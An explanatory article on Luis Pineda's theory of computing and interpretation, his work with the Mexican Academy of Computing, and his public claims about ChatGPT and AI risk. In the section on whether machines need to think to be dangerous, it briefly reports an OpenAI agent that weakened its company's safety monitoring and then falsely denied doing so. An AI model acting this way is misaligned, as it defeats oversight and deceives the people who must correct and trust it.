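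*The Mode of Computing* (Pineda, 2019) developed this into a general theory, and a journal version appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2024. A "mode of computing" is the medium and basic operations that turn an input into an output. Digital computers use the algorithmic mode, while analogue computers, quantum computers and the entropic memory use other modes. This classification is open to dispute. For example, Pineda considers "quantum algorithm" an informal term, but computer scientists define quantum algorithms as exact sequences of operations, which an ordinary computer can simulate, though often very slowly.

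Pineda places neural networks in the algorithmic mode when they run on ordinary computers. He says they only simulate the distributed representations that his own kind of computing really has. But all the memory experiments also ran on ordinary computers. He accepts that current versions are simulations and suggests building parallel hardware for them. Until someone does, his objection to neural networks applies equally to the entropic memory.

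In *Representation and Interpretation in Artificial and Natural Computing*, Pineda's (2025) central argument is that computing needs both a process that changes representations and somebody who understands them. A computer changes one string of symbols into another, and people decide what the strings stand for. Pineda compares symbols without an interpreter to stones on a river bed that the water has wrinkled. In artificial computing, the machine changes the representations and a person interprets them. If brains compute, the same individual does both, and Pineda regards conscious experience as part of that process.

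He builds this on a scheme by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who described a computer as a stack of levels, with circuits near the bottom, symbols above them and knowledge at the top. Newell thought the machine itself could have the knowledge. Pineda keeps the stack but attributes the knowledge to the people who use the machine, and replaces the symbol level with the mode of computing. In his view, the brain should have a corresponding level just below knowledge. Nobody knows what it is, but he thinks finding it would solve the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes give rise to experience.

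In 2019 Pineda treated natural computing as something that brains do. He was more cautious in the 2025 preprint, where he called it "putative" and allowed that it might not exist, in which case the mind would not be a computational process.

He is also more careful about whether other modes could be more powerful than a Turing machine. He now argues that the test is whether one of them could compute a function that has no algorithm. This would refute Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute everything computable. He imagines a demon that computes one such function, and then a real device that does the same. The thought experiment shows what a refutation would require, but it assumes the device and gives no reason to think that one is possible.

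### Could a machine be its own interpreter?

Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how its states affect one another and produce behaviour, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can agree that symbols need an interpreter and reply that a machine with the right organization would be an interpreter. This reply is a problem for Pineda's argument because he already accepts that the computing system and the interpreter are the same in a brain.

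One of his answers relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions to give good answers in Chinese without understanding them. Functionalists usually respond that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system could understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Even without that response, the thought experiment shows only that someone can manipulate symbols without understanding them, not that every system that manipulates symbols lacks understanding.

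Pineda also asks who reads the symbols if the brain has its own language. A reader inside the head would seem to need another reader, and so on. Functionalists do not need an inner reader, because on their account a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with perception, action and other symbols.

Pineda associates machines with predictable behaviour and minds with a moderate amount of indeterminacy. But he adds that indeterminacy is not enough for a mind, and his own memory program already makes random choices. He also says there is no evidence that anything experiences the world except people and animals with sufficiently developed nervous systems. This lack of evidence is a reason to doubt claims that machines are conscious, but it does not prove that conscious machines are impossible.

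Pineda holds that consciousness would depend on the brain's mode of computing, including its physical material, while a functionalist holds that any material with the same organization would suffice. Pineda can't yet say which property of the material matters, so his position is a hypothesis about the brain. Better performance by AI systems would not settle the disagreement, because his argument would apply equally to a digital computer that behaved exactly like a person.

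His theory rules out understanding in present digital computers and the neural networks that run on them, but not in every artefact. He mentions hybrid systems that join machinery to the biological organs behind higher mental functions, and the theory would also allow engineers to build a device with the brain's mode of computing once somebody has identified it. He might not call such a device a machine, however, since he suggests that the less determinate a thing is, the less of a machine it is.

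The theory has attracted little published discussion. By April 2026, UNAM's record listed three citations of the journal article in Scopus and one in Web of Science, another citation database. *When does a control system compute?* (2026), by other researchers, proposes a similar requirement but doesn't limit it to minds like ours. It requires a "representational entity", a physical thing that has the problem and wants the answer, and cites an application of the same model to bacteria. Pineda would need to explain why a bacterium cannot fill that role, or accept that interpretation can occur without a nervous system.

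## The Mexican Academy of Computing and public statements on AI, 2015 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, Pineda used a magazine article, a lecture and a university forum to present to a wider public his argument that computers need people to interpret them. Earlier, as founding president of AMEXCOMP, he had edited two books on the state of computing in Mexico.

### The academy and its books

The academy held its second annual meeting on 17 November 2016, according to *La Computación en México por especialidades académicas* (Pineda Cortés, 2017). If the meetings were yearly from the start, the first was in 2015. In 2017 Pineda headed a board of six. Luis Enrique Sucar, of the national institute for astrophysics, optics and electronics (INAOE) in Puebla, was vice-president, and Carlos Coello Coello, of the research centre CINVESTAV, was treasurer. The other members were Christian Lemaitre León,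 Francisco Cantú Ortiz and Jesús Favela.

One of the academy's aims was to explain what computing research is. In Pineda's view, people confuse it with using spreadsheets, running a company's databases, giving technical support or writing phone apps. He hoped to reach the academy's members as well as students, other scientists and the officials who decide science policy.

UNAM lists two AMEXCOMP books under his name. *Políticas y Estrategias para el Desarrollo de la Computación en México* (2016) covers policy and discusses how computing research in Mexico takes place mainly in universities. The 2017 book continues that discussion from an academic point of view and surveys what researchers in each specialty do and where they work.

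CONACYT paid for the survey. Each of the academy's eight sections met in person during 2016 to plan a chapter, and a smaller group of researchers did the writing. The board, the section coordinators and the main authors then met twice to read the drafts aloud and comment on them. Pineda coordinated the work, edited the text for style and co-wrote three of the four chapters on AI, those on reasoning, language and service robots.

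In the introduction, Pineda Cortés writes that Mexico has no companies that develop advanced computing technology, so there is almost no research work outside universities, and universities have very few posts. He says most graduates take jobs that call for software engineering, so many of them know only a small part of the discipline and have little idea of the opportunities it offers.

He gives no employment figures for this, and "no companies" may be too sweeping. Two of the reasoning chapter's eleven authors worked for businesses, one at T-Systems México and the other at Grupo BAL. This shows that some researchers had found work in industry, though not that either company was developing advanced technology.

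The survey has no chapters on the theory of computation, programming languages, computer graphics (the subject of Pineda's doctorate), large databases, networks or security. The introduction lists these gaps, which exist because the academy had too few members in those fields. Half of the eight chapters are about AI, but this reflects the academy's membership and is not a reliable measure of how Mexican researchers divided their time.

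Sucar made similar complaints in March 2017 at a seminar on AI in Mexico's future. He said that Mexicans did good AI research but worked in small groups (Bonilla, 2017, *México frente al desarrollo de inteligencia artificial*). Neither UNAM nor CONACYT, which ran the country's two largest research systems, had a centre devoted solely to computing and AI. He also thought that undergraduate teaching was weak and that companies did little research.

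Sucar wanted schools to teach problem-solving, abstraction, algorithms and data handling instead of how to use software packages. He asked for more mathematics in computing degrees and criticized postgraduate and research programmes as too short-term. Bonilla introduces him as an INAOE researcher, so these proposals are not necessarily the academy's or Pineda's. His opinion of industry does not independently confirm the survey's, because he was the academy's vice-president and co-wrote the survey.

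According to his Tecnológico de Monterrey biography, Pineda is also a regular member of the Mexican Academy of Sciences and has two Mexican patents. The awards section of his UNAM record lists only his research grades, his performance bonus and a grant for a sabbatical in 2011.

### Data, information and fallible reasoning

The survey's chapter on reasoning credits machines with much more than Pineda's later statements do. He and his co-authors call it a fact that machines can represent knowledge and reason, for example to make a diagnosis, a decision or a plan. Their example of the process is a puddle in front of a house, which could come from rain or a broken pipe. If it is a pipe, the owner, who cares about saving water, decides to stop the leak and then plans how to do it. Golem-III went through the same steps of diagnosis, decision and planning when it could not find the beer.

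Pineda and Raymundo Morado, a philosopher at UNAM, wrote about AI in *Inteligencia artificial* (2023), published by the university magazine Nuevos Diálogos. They warned that people misuse words when they talk about the "knowledge" in a database or the "intelligence" of an artificial agent. They compared computers to toys, arguing that a child who treats a toy as a person does not make it one, although the child behaves differently while playing.

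Their main distinction is between data and information. Data are records in some material, such as writing in a notebook or the contents of a computer's memory. They become information only when a human interprets them. A drawing of the rings in a tree trunk is data. Someone who takes the rings to show the tree's age has a belief, which becomes knowledge once confirmed. The signals a telescope collects are likewise only data until an astronomer interprets them.

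The distinction is a useful warning that a large collection of records is not a large collection of knowledge, and that two people can interpret the same records differently. It is less useful for deciding what machines can do. Suppose a program counts a tree's rings in a photograph, works out the tree's age and uses it to choose which trees a forester should fell. By Pineda and Morado's definition, the program has handled only data, however accurate it is, because no person has interpreted the picture. But their definition assumes that the interpreters are "human beings", so it is not evidence that machines cannot interpret anything. That claim needs a separate argument, which Pineda tried to supply in his work on the mode of computing.

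The other half of the article is about error. Early AI researchers looked for infallible answers, which suited mathematics and logic. Pineda and Morado argue that most everyday intelligence is fallible, because people generalize from examples, reason by analogy and reach provisional conclusions. An artificial system that reasons non-monotonically, as Golem-III does, will also sometimes be wrong, but it can correct itself.

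They probably wrote at least part of the article before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, since a footnote cites a web page they consulted on 31 October 2022. Their examples of machines that talk are Siri and Alexa. They write that neural networks cannot manipulate symbols and are very limited as models of thought, and that conversation in complex surroundings is still very hard to design. They agree with Alan Turing that intelligent conversation on any subject is an important sign of intelligence, and joke that some people often seem unable to pass that test.

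### Who decides when a program decides?

One paragraph of the article gives only Pineda's view on whether intelligent machines could have rights, because the question divides opinion. He argues that they could not, because AI systems lack intentionality, the property of being about something, which philosophers attribute to thoughts and beliefs. Without it, he says, they have no free will and make no genuine decisions.

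Pineda uses a chess program as an example. The program determines every move in advance, but the programmer doesn't know any of them because no human can search so many possibilities. Pineda concludes that the programmer really decides, without being aware of it. He applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars and automatic weapons.

This uses the word "decide" very loosely. A person normally has to consider an option to choose it, and the programmer of a chess program has never seen the position on the board. The description fits a trained neural network even less well, since its behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote by hand.

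Pineda then says that a program, like a work of art, is neither good nor bad, and that ethical responsibility falls on whoever uses it in a particular situation. This is hard to reconcile with the chess example. If the programmer makes a self-driving car's decisions, it is odd to hold only the passenger responsible for them. Pineda could answer that programmers are not responsible for consequences nobody could foresee, but often the passenger cannot foresee them either. A manufacturer that sells a car with faulty brakes shares the blame for an accident they cause, and Pineda gives no reason to treat faulty software differently.

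His conclusion about rights doesn't depend on the chess example. Someone could accept that a program makes its own decisions and still deny it rights because it feels nothing.

### The ChatGPT lecture

On 29 August 2023, Pineda gave a lecture on Turing, ChatGPT and the promises of AI. It opened a monthly series of public meetings run by the Mexican Academy of Sciences and UNAM's Centre for Complexity Sciences. Pineda explained that ChatGPT is a neural network that predicts the next word from the text it has already seen (Rueda, 2023, *La AMC y el C3 inauguran CITA con un panel interdisciplinario*). Given "Sor Juana", the name of a seventeenth-century Mexican poet, it might add "was a". It then takes the longer phrase as its new input, adds "writer", and so on.

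He also described a later stage of training that penalizes inappropriate language. It relies on a great many people to label phrases the system should avoid.

Pineda then argued that ChatGPT does not think, because it produces falsehoods, contradicts itself and makes errors of judgement. He said that being stubborn and contradictory is a sign of not thinking.

People also do all of these things, and nobody concludes that they never think. When someone stubbornly contradicts himself, a friend may tell him that he isn't thinking, but the friend means only at that moment. In the same way, the argument applies only to ChatGPT's wrong answers. It is also hard to reconcile with the article Pineda had just published, in which he and Morado accepted that an intelligent system can make mistakes.

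The two can be reconciled. Pineda and Morado defended a fallible kind of reasoning in which the reasoner gives up a conclusion when new information counts against it, whereas a stubborn reasoner keeps it. On this reading, Pineda's complaint is that ChatGPT fails to correct itself, which is a more serious fault than being wrong. But chatbots often change an answer when a user objects, sometimes even when the first answer was right, which may be poor reasoning but isn't stubbornness.

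AI systems have also improved a great deal since the lecture. In October 2026, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate computation, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. A proof has to be consistent from beginning to end, so Pineda can no longer identify what such a system lacks by pointing to contradictions in ChatGPT's 2023 answers.

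Pineda can reply that performance is not understanding, because in his theory a proof means something only to the people who read it. He could add that consistency is necessary for thought but not sufficient, so a flawless proof would not show that ChatGPT thinks, even though its contradictions in 2023 counted against it. This position is coherent, but it means that his case against machine thought now rests on his theory of interpretation rather than on mistakes an audience can see.

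### Would a machine need to think to be dangerous?

Pineda also concluded in the lecture that, since ChatGPT does not think, the idea that machines will dominate the world has no basis.

This does not follow, even if he is right about thinking. A chess program can defeat a world champion even if, as he holds, it makes no decisions. Safety depends on what a system can do and whether people can stop it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The false denial fits Pineda's 2023 description of ChatGPT rather well, but that does not make the agent any easier to supervise.

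One such incident is very far from world domination, and Pineda may be right that machines will never dominate the world. But his argument about the machine's inner life doesn't establish this, because the fear is about how the machine will behave.

In Nuevos Diálogos, Pineda and Morado also mention harms from AI, which include manipulation of public opinion, lost jobs, pedestrians killed by self-driving cars, military robots that kill soldiers on their own side, and surveillance by states and large corporations. They compare access to computing with a banking system in which ordinary citizens can use only the lowest tier, companies the next, and governments and global conglomerates the highest. Several of these harms come from the people who control the technology, which fits Pineda's emphasis on human responsibility. Three years later, Oliva (2026) reported in *Más allá del algoritmo; la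 UNAM analiza las amenazas políticas y afectivas* that specialists at UNAM were still warning about concentrated power, as well as about mental health and autonomous technology.

### The November 2026 forum

Pineda returned to these questions in late November 2026, in a session on possible futures at a two-day UNAM forum on the dilemmas of AI. Sociedad Noticias' *UNAM analiza los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial y plantea una estrategia* (2026) reports his view that AI systems execute instructions but have no understanding or consciousness in the human sense. He held that only people interpret, think and act consciously, and that nobody should confuse intentionality, emotion and free will with the operations of a machine.

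As reported, this version no longer relies on the machine's mistakes and is closer to his academic work. The phrase "execute instructions" can mislead, though, because every program executes instructions at the level of the processor, and we can infer little from that about whether a system will do what its user wanted. OpenAI's agent was also executing instructions in that sense when it weakened the monitoring.

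Alberto Verjovsky, a mathematician at UNAM's Cuernavaca campus, said in Periódico Zócalo's *La IA ya sobrepasó la inteligencia humana* that AI had already surpassed human intelligence. This does not necessarily contradict Pineda's view. If intelligence means solving hard problems, a machine could surpass people at it and still lack the consciousness Pineda has in mind.

### Education, jobs and policy

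Pineda's practical advice has changed little. In the 2023 lecture he called a much more educated and critical society the only long-term solution to the spread of generative AI. In 2026 he again said that using AI well requires people with enough academic training to judge its results. This follows from his theory, because if machines cannot interpret their output, people must do it.

Education alone is a limited safeguard. Very few people could check a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by reading it, which is one reason to use a program like Lean. Even a well-educated public can't inspect an agent running inside a company.

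Rueda reports that Pineda expected AI to replace some workers and create a need for better-qualified professionals. He also expected it to require new ways of thinking about and evaluating education. He did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or say which ones.

At the opening of the 2026 forum, UNAM's rector, Leonardo Lomelí, cited a regional index that counts 63 master's and 21 doctoral programmes related to AI at accredited Mexican universities, according to Almomento's *UNAM / Imprescindible, someter a escrutinio la inteligencia artificial con rigor* (2026). The index places Mexico eighth among 20 countries, in a group that has useful resources but still faces gaps in deploying AI independently. These counts do not measure whether graduates can find research work, the problem Pineda raised in the AMEXCOMP survey nine years earlier.

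Reports of his talks contain no proposal from him on regulation. After the 2023 lecture, Alejandro Pisanty of UNAM's chemistry faculty argued for considering AI one application at a time instead of trying to regulate everything, and the lawyer Pedro Salazar warned against its use in judicial decisions. In their article, Pineda and Morado ask whether developers could verify new methods before releasing them and explain a system's decisions to the people affected, as a 2017 declaration from Barcelona had demanded, but they leave both questions open. At the 2026 forum, Itzul Girón, founder of the Mexican laboratory Celestial Dynamics, called for a national AI strategy. She wanted the government to start with the problems it hoped to solve, in areas such as health, water, security and education, and with the data it had for solving them.
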